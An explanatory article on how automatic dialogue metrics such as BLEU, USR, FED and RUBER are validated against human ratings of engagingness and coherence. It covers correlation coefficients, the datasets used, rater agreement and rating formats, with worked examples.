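# How well automatic dialogue metrics agree with human judgements of engagingness and coherence, and what Spearman correlation can show

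## How a dialogue metric is checked against human ratings

An automatic dialogue metric scores the quality of a chatbot's reply, a whole conversation or the chatbot itself, without a person involved at the time of scoring. Researchers trust such a metric to the extent that its scores agree with human ratings of the same replies or conversations. They usually express the agreement as a correlation, a number between -1 and 1, where 0 means the two sets of scores show no common trend. Two qualities they often study are engagingness, which is how far a reply or conversation holds a person's interest and invites them to go on, and coherence, which is how well a reply fits and follows from the conversation before it. Published correlations for engagingness are often below 0.3, while those for coherence range from near zero to above 0.7, depending on the dataset. A low correlation may mean that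 the metric is poor, but it can also result from noisy human ratings, the way the coefficient is calculated, or testing the metric on an unfamiliar kind of conversation.

### Why developers want automatic scores

Asking people is the most accurate way to find out whether a chatbot talks well, but it takes time, money and organisation. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra, 2020) points out that a developer who waits days for ratings after each small change to a model cannot try many changes. For one track of the ninth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC9), the organisers spent $2,500 on Facebook advertisements to bring volunteers to 11 chatbots. *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9* (Mehri, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reports 2,960 conversations long enough to use, and three crowd workers had to rate each one that was assessed.

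Mehri, Choi and colleagues (2022) note in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* that human ratings of the same utterance often differ significantly, and that one rater's scores can shift with mood. They conclude that metrics are cheaper, faster and more consistent than people but far less accurate, so metrics should supplement human evaluation and not replace it. A bad metric can do damage because developers tune their systems to it. In ConvAI2, an earlier chatbot contest, the system with the best automatic scores did worse when people rated it.

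The first metrics came from machine translation. The best known is BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a machine's output shares with an answer written by a person (the reference). This makes some sense for translation, where the source sentence limits what a good answer can say, but many different replies can suit the same conversation. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which two friends are planning an evening and one suggests a film. The reference reply rejects the idea and asks for something active. A chatbot's reply accepts happily and mentions that the film about Turing is out. Both replies are fine, but BLEU gives the chatbot's reply a score of 0 because the two share no words.

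A conversation can have many good replies, which dialogue researchers call the one-to-many problem, so a metric based on word overlap with a reference reply can score a good reply too low. It can also score a bad reply too high. In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) strung together the ten most common tokens in a dataset and used the result as the reply to every conversation. It beat a trained chatbot by 3.6 points on F-1, a word-overlap score. Collecting several references per conversation helps a little, but nobody can write down every good reply. Many later metrics are therefore reference-free, meaning they score a reply from the conversation alone.

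Liu and colleagues also tested metrics that compare word meanings as vectors. These metrics separated stronger chatbots from weaker ones by statistically significant margins, but their scores correlated weakly with human ratings on one dataset and not at all on another. They concluded that a metric can show significant differences between chatbots in a quality that doesn't matter to people, and that only a comparison with human ratings will reveal this.

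### The validation procedure

Mehri and Eskenazi followed the usual steps in their USR study. They took 60 conversation openings from Topical-Chat, a large collection of conversations between two people about facts supplied to them. For each opening they gathered six replies: four from one neural chatbot under different decoding settings (ways of choosing the next word), the original speaker's reply, and a new one that a person wrote for the study. They wanted replies of varying quality so they could test whether the metric could distinguish good from bad. Six dialogue researchers first rated a small batch, compared notes and rewrote the instructions. They then rated the replies, three researchers to each, on six questions such as whether the reply was interesting and whether it was a valid continuation. Mehri and Eskenazi scored the same 360 replies with the metric and correlated its scores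 with the human ratings.

*A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) defines a metric as a function that takes a conversation c, a reply r and, if it needs one, a reference g, and returns a score s. People look at c and r and give a quality score q. Scoring n replies produces a list of metric scores S and a list of human scores Q, and the correlation between S and Q measures how well the metric agrees with the human ratings.

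The choices made at each step affect the result. *Predictive Engagement* (Ghazarian, Weischedel and colleagues, 2019) used ratings of 300 replies from a simple chatbot, most of them off-topic, and added 300 replies that people had written to the same prompts. The human-written replies were mostly relevant but not always engaging. One existing relevance metric had a Spearman correlation with overall quality of 0.45 on the chatbot's replies, 0.12 on the human-written replies, and 0.55 on all 600 together.

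Rating procedures also vary between studies. In *GRADE*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2020) used crowd workers, discarded anyone who failed an attention check, and had eight to ten people rate the coherence of each reply from 1 to 5. For the sixth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC6), *End-to-end Conversation Modeling Track in DSTC6* (Hori and Hori, 2017) used customer-service exchanges from Twitter and collected 19 system outputs from six teams. According to *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems* (2021), ten crowd workers rated each of these replies for relevance only.

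In all of these studies, raters judge one reply to a fixed opening. In a second design, people talk with the chatbot first and raters judge the conversation afterwards. For *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) took conversations released by the Google team behind the chatbot Meena, hid which system was speaking, and had five workers rate three replies from each conversation and then the conversation as a whole. DSTC9 did something similar with its volunteers from Facebook. Live conversations can reveal faults that don't show in a single reply, such as a chatbot contradicting itself ten turns later.

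### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Pearson's coefficient measures how close the paired values lie to a straight line. For human ratings x and metric scores y, with means x̄ and ȳ:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's applied to ranks. Sort the items by human rating and number them, do the same by metric score, and correlate the two sets of numbers. If no two items share a rank, the calculation reduces to

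ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the gap between an item's two ranks. Kendall's coefficient looks at items two at a time. A pair is concordant if both lists put the same item higher and discordant if they disagree, and the coefficient is

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Take five replies that people rate 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and that a metric scores 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7.

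| Reply | Human rating | Metric score | Human rank | Metric rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 0.4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 0.9 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 0.7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared gaps add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8. Pearson's coefficient for the same data is 0.82. Kendall's is only 0.6, because the metric and the human ratings put eight of the ten pairs of replies in the same order and two in the opposite order. Kendall and Spearman values from different papers are therefore not comparable. If the metric had given reply D a 9 instead of 0.9, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients would not change, because D already had the highest score, but Pearson's would fall to 0.39. Spearman's coefficient is attractive for metrics with arbitrary units mainly because it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Ties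 are one of its weaknesses.

Five replies is also a very small sample. Of the 120 possible orders of five replies, eight would give a Spearman correlation of 0.8 or more, so a metric that scored at random would do this well about once in fifteen tries. Most published correlations therefore come with a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least that strong if the true correlation were zero.

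### Replies, conversations or chatbots

Researchers can calculate Spearman correlation across single replies (turn level), whole conversations (dialogue level) or chatbots (system level). For a system-level correlation, they first average each chatbot's human scores and, separately, its metric scores, then correlate the two sets of averages.

On Topical-Chat, the USR metric has a turn-level Spearman correlation of 0.42 and a system-level correlation of 1.0. Part of the rise comes from averaging, which removes much of the noise in individual scores. A perfect correlation is also easier to get with few systems. Yeh and colleagues count five in that dataset, and a random ranking of five matches the human ranking once in 120 tries on average. One of the five is evidently the set of new human-written replies, which averaged 4.80 out of 5 for overall quality, while the chatbot's four settings averaged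 between 2.29 and 2.76. Two of the datasets in the 2021 assessment have just two systems, so their system-level Spearman correlation can only be 1 or -1 unless the systems tie.

Comparing eleven systems is better than comparing fewer, but a single system can still change the correlation a lot. At DSTC9 the organisers ran FED, a reference-free metric, on the contest conversations and found a system-level Spearman correlation of 0.49 with human ratings (p = 0.13). In their published averages, people ranked one chatbot tenth and FED ranked it second. That chatbot accounts for more than half of the sum of squared rank differences (Σd²), and without it the correlation for the remaining ten is 0.75. The number of turns volunteers stayed for correlated more strongly with the human ratings than FED did, at 0.94.

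### The datasets that recur

Collecting ratings is expensive, so researchers reuse the same few datasets. Most are named after the metric or contest that produced them. "Seq2Seq" in the table is an early neural design that reads the conversation and writes a reply word by word, usually with an LSTM network. The Transformer is the newer design used in today's language models. A "ranker" picks its reply from a stored list.

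| Dataset | Conversations | Size | Who produced the replies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR | Topical-Chat (supplied facts) and PersonaChat (assigned personas) | 360 and 300 replies, 3 raters each | Transformer; Seq2Seq, LSTM language model, memory network; people | Mehri and Eskenazi |
| GRADE | DailyDialog, ConvAI2 and EmpatheticDialogues (everyday chat) | 1,200 replies, 8 to 10 raters each | Transformer generator and ranker, BERT ranker, DialoGPT | Huang and colleagues |
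| HolisticEval | DailyDialog | 200 replies, coherence only | LSTM Seq2Seq | Yeh and colleagues |
| PredictiveEngage | DailyDialog | 600 replies | Seq2Seq; people | Ghazarian and colleagues |
| FED | Live chats | 124 conversations and 372 replies from them, 5 raters each | Meena, Mitsuku; people | Mehri and Eskenazi |
| DSTC6 | Twitter customer service | 40,000 replies, 10 raters each | Contest entries, mostly LSTM Seq2Seq | Hori and Hori |
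| DSTC9 | Live chats with volunteers | 2,200 conversations, 3 raters each | 11 systems, some built on PLATO-2 or DialoGPT | Mehri and colleagues |

The datasets differ in size by a factor of 200, and also in how much conversation they give a metric. HolisticEval and PredictiveEngage give it one line, while DSTC9 conversations average 27 utterances. The chatbots are also old. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024) object in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* that most of these replies come from systems so weak that a metric can look good just by spotting their obvious faults.

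### The 2021 assessment

By 2021 the literature had dozens of metrics, and most of their developers had tested them on different data. Yeh and colleagues ran 23 of them on the seven collections above, which they split by source into ten datasets. They used a metric's released version if it had one, trained three others themselves on DailyDialog, and mostly left out metrics with no public code. Metrics that need a reference could run on only six datasets (the two USR sets, the three GRADE sets and DSTC6), while reference-free metrics ran on all ten. For each metric and dataset, they report Pearson and Spearman correlations and mark those that are not significant at the 0.05 level. They also split the results by quality rated, conversation length and type of chatbot, and tried averaging several metrics into one.

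Two of the assessment's three authors created both the USR and FED metrics and the datasets of the same names, although the code for the whole assessment is public. The assessment used a version of USR trained on Topical-Chat, which gives it an advantage on one of the ten datasets. It also used reduced forms of several metrics, such as PredictiveEngage without the relevance score its inventors combined it with, and HolisticEval without its diversity measure. The paper lists 11 systems for DSTC6 and 20 for DSTC9, but the organisers report 19 and 11, so the two figures look swapped.

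### From word overlap to language models

In 2016, Liu and colleagues had 25 volunteers (two of whom they later excluded) rate replies to 20 contexts from Twitter and 20 from a technical help forum for Ubuntu, an operating system. The Spearman correlations of the word-based metrics with these ratings lay between 0.12 and 0.36 on Twitter, and none differed reliably from zero on Ubuntu. The ratings from two random halves of the volunteers correlated at about 0.95. Trained metrics followed, including ADEM (2017), which was trained on human ratings, and RUBER (2018), which was trained without them to tell real replies from mismatched ones. From 2019, most new metrics, including USR, GRADE and FED, were built on a pretrained language model such as BERT. Participants in a 2021 workshop judged the results moderate and criticised the metrics for covering few qualities and performing poorly on new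 data.

Researchers then began to use LLM judges, which are large language models prompted to rate a reply or conversation. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Very Large Language Models on Dialog Evaluation* (2023) describes an early test on FED, with three rated examples in the prompt. Several prompting methods appeared the same year, and Mendonça and colleagues show that the developers of these methods tested them largely on the older collections. For example, GPTScore was tested on FED and G-Eval on the Topical-Chat half of USR. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2023), a large comparison, replaced the ratings in all its conversation-level datasets except FED with new ones from GPT-4, because some of the datasets had only one rater per item or poor agreement among raters. On the re-rated datasets, a high correlation means agreement with GPT-4, but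 not necessarily with people.

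## What people judge when they rate engagingness and coherence

A published correlation for engagingness or coherence compares a metric's scores with the answers a particular group of people gave to a particular question. The question, the people who answer it and the amount of conversation they see vary between datasets. Some datasets use questions that mention neither engagingness nor coherence.

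### The questions raters answered

FED has the longest list of questions. Mehri and Eskenazi asked whether each reply was interesting, engaging, specific to the conversation, relevant, correct (rather than a misunderstanding), semantically appropriate, understandable and fluently written. For whole conversations, they asked whether the chatbot was coherent, recovered from its errors, gave consistent information, varied its responses, discussed topics in depth, had a likeable personality, understood the user, adapted to their interests, and was informative and inquisitive. Both sets of questions end with one about the overall impression.

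FED's raters judged engagingness only for single replies and coherence only for whole conversations, so an engagingness result on FED is based on a ranking of 372 replies and a coherence result on a ranking of 124 conversations. Whether raters judge replies or conversations makes a difference. They scored the chatbot Meena's single replies at 2.75 out of 3 for engagingness and the human speakers' replies at 2.49, but they rated the human conversations higher than Meena's on all ten conversation-level qualities.

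Mehri and Eskenazi's USR study has no ratings named engagingness or coherence. Its closest questions are Interesting and Maintains Context, so any figure for engagingness on USR data must come from a rating with another name. The HolisticEval ratings come from *Towards Holistic and Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Generation* (Pang, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2020), which covers coherence, fluency, diversity and self-consistency but not engagingness. *ENDEX* (2022) presents EnDex, an engagingness metric trained on reactions to Reddit posts, and tests it partly on 150 Reddit replies that crowd workers marked as engaging or not.

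The twelfth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC12) dropped the terms "engagingness" and "coherence". Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*, list its ten qualities as empathy, trust, skill, talent, capability, relevance, non-repetition, proactivity, curiosity and overall quality.

| Dataset | Closest question to engagingness | Closest question to coherence | Raters and scale |
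|---|---|---|---|
| USR | "Is the response dull or interesting?" | Is the reply a valid continuation of the conversation? | 3 dialogue researchers, 1 to 3 |
| FED | "Is the response engaging?" | Is the system coherent throughout, with a good conversation flow? | 5 crowd workers; no, somewhat, yes |
| HolisticEval | None | How meaningful is the reply in the context of the line before it? | 10 crowd workers, 1 to 5 |
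| GRADE | None | How coherent is the reply? | 8 to 10 crowd workers, 1 to 5 |
| EnDex | "Does the Reply express engagement in a dialogue context?" | None | 3 crowd workers, engaging or not |
| DSTC12 | "How much did the chatbot try to get to know you?" | Do the replies address the context well? | Students who had the conversation |

The same ratings can go by two names. *ENDEX* describes GRADE's ratings as coherence ratings, as did the people who collected them. Yeh and colleagues say that most of their datasets have a score for overall quality and name only HolisticEval as limited to coherence, which suggests that they count GRADE's ratings as overall quality.

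### Interest, enjoyment, curiosity and time spent

Mehri and Eskenazi worried that interest is a matter of taste, since some people find football interesting and others don't, so they gave USR's raters a definition they call somewhat rigid. A generic reply such as "thats true . i agree ." gets 1. A reply with an opinion or thought that could draw the other person into the conversation gets 2, and one that presents an interesting fact gets 3. The middle score is close to what other studies call engagingness, and the top score is for information. FED's raters score the two qualities separately and judge whether the reply would interest "the average person", so they have to predict someone else's reaction.

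EnDex's raters answer a different question, which is whether a reply "expresses engagement". This describes the person who wrote the reply, who can be enthusiastic without making anyone want to answer. The instructions mix the writer's engagement with the reply's effect on the reader. They define a reply as engaged if it is emotional or informative, uses funny or creative language, or actively seeks conversation, and as non-engaged if it is generic, plain or "self-talking". The metric's training data measure only readers' reactions to a post: how positive the responses were, how many there were, how many upvotes the post got, and how much attention it attracted.

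That last part is meant to capture time spent, but its formula doesn't include time. It is the largest number of content words in any response to the post, plus ten for each response that its writer later edited. Time is also an uncertain sign of interest. At DSTC9, conversation length followed the human ratings closely, but a user may also stay longer because the chatbot keeps misunderstanding a simple request.

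Enjoyment is hard to separate from interest. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022), people talked with ten chatbots and then rated how far they agreed that the conversation was interesting and, separately, that it was fun or enjoyable. The published averages put the chatbots in the same order on both questions, except that two adjacent chatbots switched places. At least for comparing these chatbots, asking about enjoyment as well as interest added almost no information.

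Curiosity describes the chatbot's behaviour, and a chatbot can be curious without being interesting. DSTC12 also shows how easily a metric can measure something different from what raters judge. Students rated curiosity by how much the chatbot tried to get to know them. The organisers' baseline, a language model, was prompted to rate it by how much the chatbot explored the topic further and encouraged deeper discussion. A chatbot that asked ten good questions about Roman history and none about the student would do well by the model's description and badly by the students'. For proactivity, the students judged whether the replies moved the conversation along different topics, while the model was prompted to rate whether the chatbot anticipated the user's needs. Some of the low correlations in that contest may come from mismatches like these.

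### Relevance, consistency and fluency

Papers also differ in how they separate coherence from related qualities. Lan, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *PONE*, define it as the relevance of a reply to its context. Pang and colleagues define it as how meaningful a reply is given the previous line, and they treat self-consistency (whether a chatbot avoids contradicting what it said earlier) as a separate quality. In *Multi-Dimensional Prompt Chaining to Improve Open-Domain Dialogue Generation* (2026), coherence includes consistency and the avoidance of repetition, disfluency and errors of meaning. *PanGu-Bot* (2022) uses a single score, "sensibility", for whether a reply is fluent, coherent and consistent with the context.

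Papers also differ in how they use these terms. *Learning from Perturbations* (2021) uses "consistency" for how closely a text relates to the dialogue history, which is almost exactly Lan and colleagues' definition of coherence. *Promoting Open-domain Dialogue Generation through Learning Pattern Information between Contexts and Responses* (2023) defines coherence as being "relevant and coherent to the context", so raters have to decide what the word means. According to *Recent Trends in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2024), many studies do not evaluate coherence and assume that their fluency scores cover it.

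HolisticEval's raters saw one line of dialogue and a reply, so a coherent reply was one that made sense after that line. FED's raters read a whole conversation and judged its flow, which depends on how topics develop and whether the chatbot keeps track of them. The HolisticEval metric has a Spearman correlation of 0.76 with the coherence ratings on its own dataset. On FED's conversations, Yeh and colleagues found a correlation of -0.30 with the overall ratings. Overall quality isn't the same as coherence, and the two datasets use different chatbots, but these results show that measuring the coherence of single replies well doesn't guarantee success on whole conversations.

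### Trying the definitions on some replies

Suppose a chatbot has already said that it has never kept a plant alive, and the user mentions planting tomatoes on a balcony at the weekend. The table has five invented replies and the ratings that someone following the written instructions would probably give. The last column uses Pang and colleagues' idea of self-consistency.

| Reply | Interesting (USR) | Maintains Context (USR) | Engaged (EnDex) | Self-consistent |
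|---|---|---|---|---|
| "An octopus has three hearts, and one stops when it swims." | 3 | 1 | Unclear | Yes |
| "Good, tomatoes like a sunny balcony." | 1 | 3 | No | Yes |
| "Which variety did you choose?" | 2 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| "Mine won a prize last year! Want to know the secret?" | 2 | 3 | Yes | No |
| "Tomato good, sun it want." | 1 | 3 | No | Yes |

The octopus reply is interesting but incoherent. EnDex's instructions don't make clear how to rate it, because its content counts in its favour, its incoherence counts against it, and they don't specify which matters more. The sunny-balcony reply is coherent but dull. The question about varieties contains no interesting information, but it is the easiest reply to answer. The prize reply fits the user's message but contradicts the chatbot's earlier statement, so a rater who saw only the last line would miss the fault. The final reply is relevant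 but not fluent, so a study that counts fluency as part of coherence would give it a lower score.

USR's instructions include real cases of the same kind. One person says there is no star in their religion, and the reply is about the Soviet Union sending a spacecraft to Venus. That reply gets the top score for naturalness and the lowest for Maintains Context. Another reply agrees with a comment about basketball free throws and then calls *Space Jam* the highest-grossing basketball film. This reply gets 3 for Interesting but only 2 for Maintains Context, because it shifts the topic.

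A chatbot can also rate high for interest but lower for coherence. Among the three chatbots that USR's raters compared on PersonaChat, the memory network, which looks up stored information to produce its reply, had the highest average for Interesting (2.56 out of 3), while the Seq2Seq model was best at maintaining context. When Ji and colleagues had different raters talk with a memory network themselves, it came second of ten chatbots for interest and seventh for staying on topic. Across all ten, the Spearman correlation between the published averages for interest and for staying on topic is only 0.39. People do distinguish the two qualities when asked about them separately, and a single quality score would hide the difference.

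### How far raters agree

Kappa is one of several measures of agreement between raters. It measures how much they agree beyond what chance would produce, where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Ordinary kappa treats ratings of 4 and 5 as the same amount of disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5, so Mehri and Eskenazi preferred to correlate one rater's scores with another's.

| Ratings | Interest or engagement | Coherence or context | Measure |
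|---|---|---|---|
| PONE, Tencent (Chinese social media) | 0.566 | 0.623 | Kappa |
| PONE, Xiaohuangji (Chinese chat) | 0.625 | 0.632 | Kappa |
| PONE, DailyDialog (English everyday chat) | 0.326 | 0.612 | Kappa |
| PONE, Cornell (English film scripts) | 0.388 | 0.468 | Kappa |
| EnDex test set | 0.34 | not rated | Fleiss' kappa (for several raters) |
| USR, Topical-Chat | 0.58 | 0.56 | Mean Spearman between pairs |
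| USR, PersonaChat | 0.43 | 0.61 | Mean Spearman between pairs |
| HolisticEval | not rated | 0.57 | Mean Spearman between raters |
| FED | 0.80 (engaging), 0.82 (interesting) | 0.81 | Spearman of one rater with the mean |

Agreement figures from different studies are comparable only if they use the same measure, and even then the raters and replies differ. Within a study, people usually agree less about engagement than about coherence, and the gap is widest for everyday chat. Lan and colleagues had three volunteers rate 100 replies from each of their chatbots on a scale from 1 to 6. For one chatbot trained on DailyDialog, the Spearman correlation between two volunteers averaged 0.56 for coherence and 0.17 for engagement, and the engagement correlation was not significantly different from zero. Topical-Chat is an exception. Its conversations come with supplied facts, and USR's definition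 gives the top score for an interesting fact, so raters may have had something concrete to look for.

FED's figures look much better, but the method inflates them. Before calculating agreement, Mehri and Eskenazi removed the rating furthest from the mean of the five if it was more than half a standard deviation away. Unless all five ratings are identical, at least one must be that far from the mean, so the rule removes a rating whenever the raters disagree at all. They then correlated each remaining rating with the mean, which raises the figures further because a mean of several people's ratings is steadier than one other person's rating. FED's 0.80 for engagingness therefore doesn't show that its raters agreed more than USR's did.

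The answer options also matter. FED's consistency question had no "somewhat" option, and agreement on it was only 0.56. On PersonaChat, agreement about whether a reply was understandable was 0.30. Mehri and Eskenazi explain that nearly all the replies were understandable, so the few disputes depended on background knowledge, such as knowing that "cod" stands for the game *Call of Duty*.

Some disagreement between raters comes from real differences in taste. When Mehri and Eskenazi calculated how each USR rater arrived at an overall score, one gave most weight to naturalness and another gave more weight to the use of facts. Clearer instructions can reduce differences in how people read a question, but a metric that gives one score per reply can't match two people who want different things. Whatever its cause, disagreement limits the correlation any metric can reach.

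### The effect of the rating format

In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019), four groups of 40 crowd workers rated replies to the same 50 Reddit conversations for coherence and readability. One group used a six-point scale. A second scored each reply from 0 to 999, relative to a human reply worth 100. A third did the same, except that an automatic formula set the value of the human reply. The fourth ranked the replies from best to worst.

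Santhanam and Shaikh measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is higher when the differences in ratings come from the replies and lower when they come from the raters. For coherence it was 0.92 with the reference fixed at 100, 0.83 on the six-point scale, 0.81 with the calculated reference and 0.80 for ranking. For coherence, only the result with the fixed reference clearly supports their conclusion that continuous scales are more reliable.

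The same study gives a reason to be cautious about that format. On the six-point scale, ratings of coherence and readability had a Spearman correlation of 0.1, so workers treated them as separate qualities. With the fixed reference, the correlation was 0.79. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect anchoring, the tendency to lean on a number already given. Raters who all start from 100 may agree with each other partly because they no longer judge the two qualities separately, which would make their agreement less useful as evidence about either one.

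Ji and colleagues used a different continuous scale, a line from 0 to 100 marked only "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree" at its ends. Workers chose a topic, talked with a chatbot and then rated statements about the conversation. Each worker also unknowingly talked with a deliberately bad chatbot that gave random and garbled replies. The researchers excluded anyone who didn't rate it reliably lower, which removed 76 of 249 workers in the first collection. To correct for harsh and lenient raters, they rescaled each worker's scores by that worker's average and spread.

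They then repeated the whole collection. The average scores of the ten chatbots in the two runs had a Pearson correlation of 0.969 overall, 0.952 for interest, 0.927 for fun, 0.899 for consistency and 0.951 for staying on topic. This is strong evidence that ordinary people's rankings of chatbots are repeatable, even on interest. It doesn't show that ratings of single conversations are as stable, because each average came from roughly 100 conversations and the chatbots ranged from good to very poor. Correlations between two workers who passed the check were most often between 0.6 and 0.7.

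### Reading a conversation and having one

The raters for USR, FED, GRADE, HolisticEval and EnDex were observers who read text that other people or machines had produced. In Ji and colleagues' study and at DSTC12, the raters were participants who had held the conversation themselves. This difference is fundamental for engagingness, because participants can say whether a conversation held their interest, while observers have to guess. Participants also know what they wanted from the conversation. However, several observers can rate exactly the same text, which makes it possible to measure their agreement, whereas two participants almost never have the same conversation.

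*AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (Garg, Fu et al., 2026) shows that automatic judges don't always agree with human reviewers. The study built a chatbot for people aged 18 to 25 who look after an ill relative or friend, and compared the language model Gemma 3 with a version trained further on 9,500 artificial support conversations. Human reviewers who didn't know which model had written which reply clearly preferred the retrained version and called it warmer. GLM 5.2, a language model acting as judge, also preferred it in 39 of the 46 pairs where its verdict stayed the same after the order of the replies was swapped. A second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, split evenly, but its verdict often changed with the order.

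Ninety young people then used one of the two chatbots, 45 each, to talk about their own concerns. They rated the retrained version 7.38 out of 10 on average and the original 7.44, a difference easily explained by chance. Of the 45 who used the retrained version, 22 found its replies too practical, compared with 6 of the 45 who used the original. None of the offline tests had covered the balance between advice and emotional support.

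Garg and colleagues suggest that observers and recipients may judge empathy differently. In one study they cite, clinicians reading patients' questions found chatbot answers more empathetic than doctors'. In another, people who took part in conversations found chatbots less empathetic than human partners. Their own result has other possible explanations. The reviewers and judges saw single replies, while the users had whole conversations. GLM 5.2 had written the training conversations, so it may have rated its own style higher. The researchers assigned users to the two chatbots by time slot, and about seven in ten of those with the original model had caregiving duties, compared with about half of the others. Separating the effect of viewpoint from these factors would require both groups to rate the same conversations, but the application hadn't stored them.

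## How rule-based and trained metrics score a reply

A dialogue metric estimates how engaging or coherent a reply is from something its developers expect to correlate with those qualities, such as the number of words the reply shares with a person's answer or the probability that a listener would complain of boredom. The metrics described here date from 2002 to 2022 and are now mainly of historical interest, but many of the correlations in the literature come from them.

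An invented exchange shows how differently the metrics work. A user says, "I ran my first marathon on Sunday and my legs still hurt." The reference reply is "Well done! How long did it take you?" The table lists four other replies with the results of three simple rules for each.

| Name | Reply | BLEU-2 | Informative words | Question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | "That is nice." | 0 | 1 | No |
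| Crowd | "Did the crowds at the finish help you forget the pain?" | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| Legend | "In the legend, the first man to run it died at the end, so you did better." | 0 | 7 | No |
| Egg | "How long did it take you to boil the egg?" | 0.58 | 4 | Yes |

### Counting words and spotting questions

BLEU-2 compares single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Six of the egg reply's ten words appear in the reference, as do five of its nine word pairs, so its BLEU-2 score is the geometric mean of 6/10 and 5/9, √(0.6 × 0.556) = 0.58. The usual version, BLEU-4, also counts sequences of three and four words. Very short replies would otherwise have an advantage, so BLEU penalises them. If a reply has c words and the reference has r, with r larger than c, BLEU multiplies the score by e^(1 − r/c). Both words of the reply "How long?" appear in the reference as a pair, but the reference has eight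 words, so the penalty lowers the score from 1 to 0.05.

The crowd reply shares two words with the reference ("did" and "you") but no word pairs, so one of the fractions in its BLEU score is zero, which makes the whole score zero. BLEU therefore gives the same score to a good question, a good story and a dull remark, and a much higher score to a nonsensical reply about an egg. BLEU is based on the assumption that a good reply uses the same wording as the reply one person happened to give.

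*Evaluation of Question Answering Systems* (2022) reprints a real case in which people rated a chatbot's reply 5 out of 5, but BLEU-2 scored it 1 on the same scale because it shared no wording with the reference. METEOR, a later metric, also accepts synonyms and different forms of the same word, and BERTScore compares words by their BERT vectors, but both still need the reference.

Two other rules ignore the reference and look for signs of an engaged speaker. The specificity rule counts informative words, meaning those not on a list of very common words such as "the" and "did". The question rule checks whether the reply asks something. Both rules correctly give the dull reply a low score, but the egg reply does well on both. The question rule also gives no credit to the legend reply, although it is probably the most interesting of the four. Ghazarian and colleagues likewise object that a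 long reply can make no sense and that a chatbot can be interesting without asking anything. The rules are still worth running as a check on more complicated metrics, because in one comparison a question detector did better than every trained metric on FED's engagingness ratings.

### Telling real replies from random ones

*RUBER* (Tao, Mou and colleagues, 2017) combines a comparison between the reply and the reference with a score for how well the reply suits the user's message. For the comparison, it represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector. It takes the largest and smallest values in each position across all the words of a sentence, joins them into one vector, and measures the angle between the reply's vector and the reference's. Common words have vectors close to zero, so they rarely supply a largest or smallest value. Nearly all the words that the egg reply shares with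 the reference are common, so they would count for less here than in BLEU.

The other part of RUBER is a neural network that takes the user's message and the reply, without the reference, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training it requires no human ratings. For each message q in a large collection, the developers take the real reply r and a reply r⁻ picked at random from elsewhere in the collection, and adjust the network to reduce

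loss = max(0, Δ − s(q, r) + s(q, r⁻))

where s is the network's score and Δ is a margin. Researchers call this a triplet loss, because each training example has three parts. Take a margin of 0.1. If the real reply scores 0.55 and the random one 0.50, the loss is 0.05, and training pushes the two scores apart. If they score 0.80 and 0.30, the loss is zero and the network stays as it is. Tao and colleagues trained on about 1.4 million message and reply pairs from Douban, a Chinese forum.

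Finally, RUBER rescales both parts to run from 0 to 1 and combines them. Suppose the legend reply gets 0.2 for similarity to the reference and 0.8 for suiting the message. The average of the two is 0.5, the geometric mean 0.4, the smaller value 0.2 and the larger 0.8. Tao and colleagues found that taking the larger value was too lenient and that the other three methods worked about equally well. Later versions kept the same idea, but BERT-RUBER uses BERT to represent the words, and PONE chooses its training examples more carefully.

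A little arithmetic shows what this kind of training can and can't teach. Suppose that half the training pairs contain the real reply and half a random one, and that a classifier has to say which is which. Let k be the number of times more common a reply is after this particular message than in the collection as a whole. The best possible classifier gives the reply a score of

k / (1 + k)

"That is nice" could follow almost anything, so its k is close to 1 and its score close to 0.5. The legend reply makes sense after a message about a marathon and almost nowhere else, so its k is large and its score is near 1. The egg reply hardly ever follows such a message, so its score is near 0. The formula does not measure how interesting a reply is. "Marathons make people's legs hurt" would also score near 1, because it is specific to this conversation, although it tells the runner nothing.

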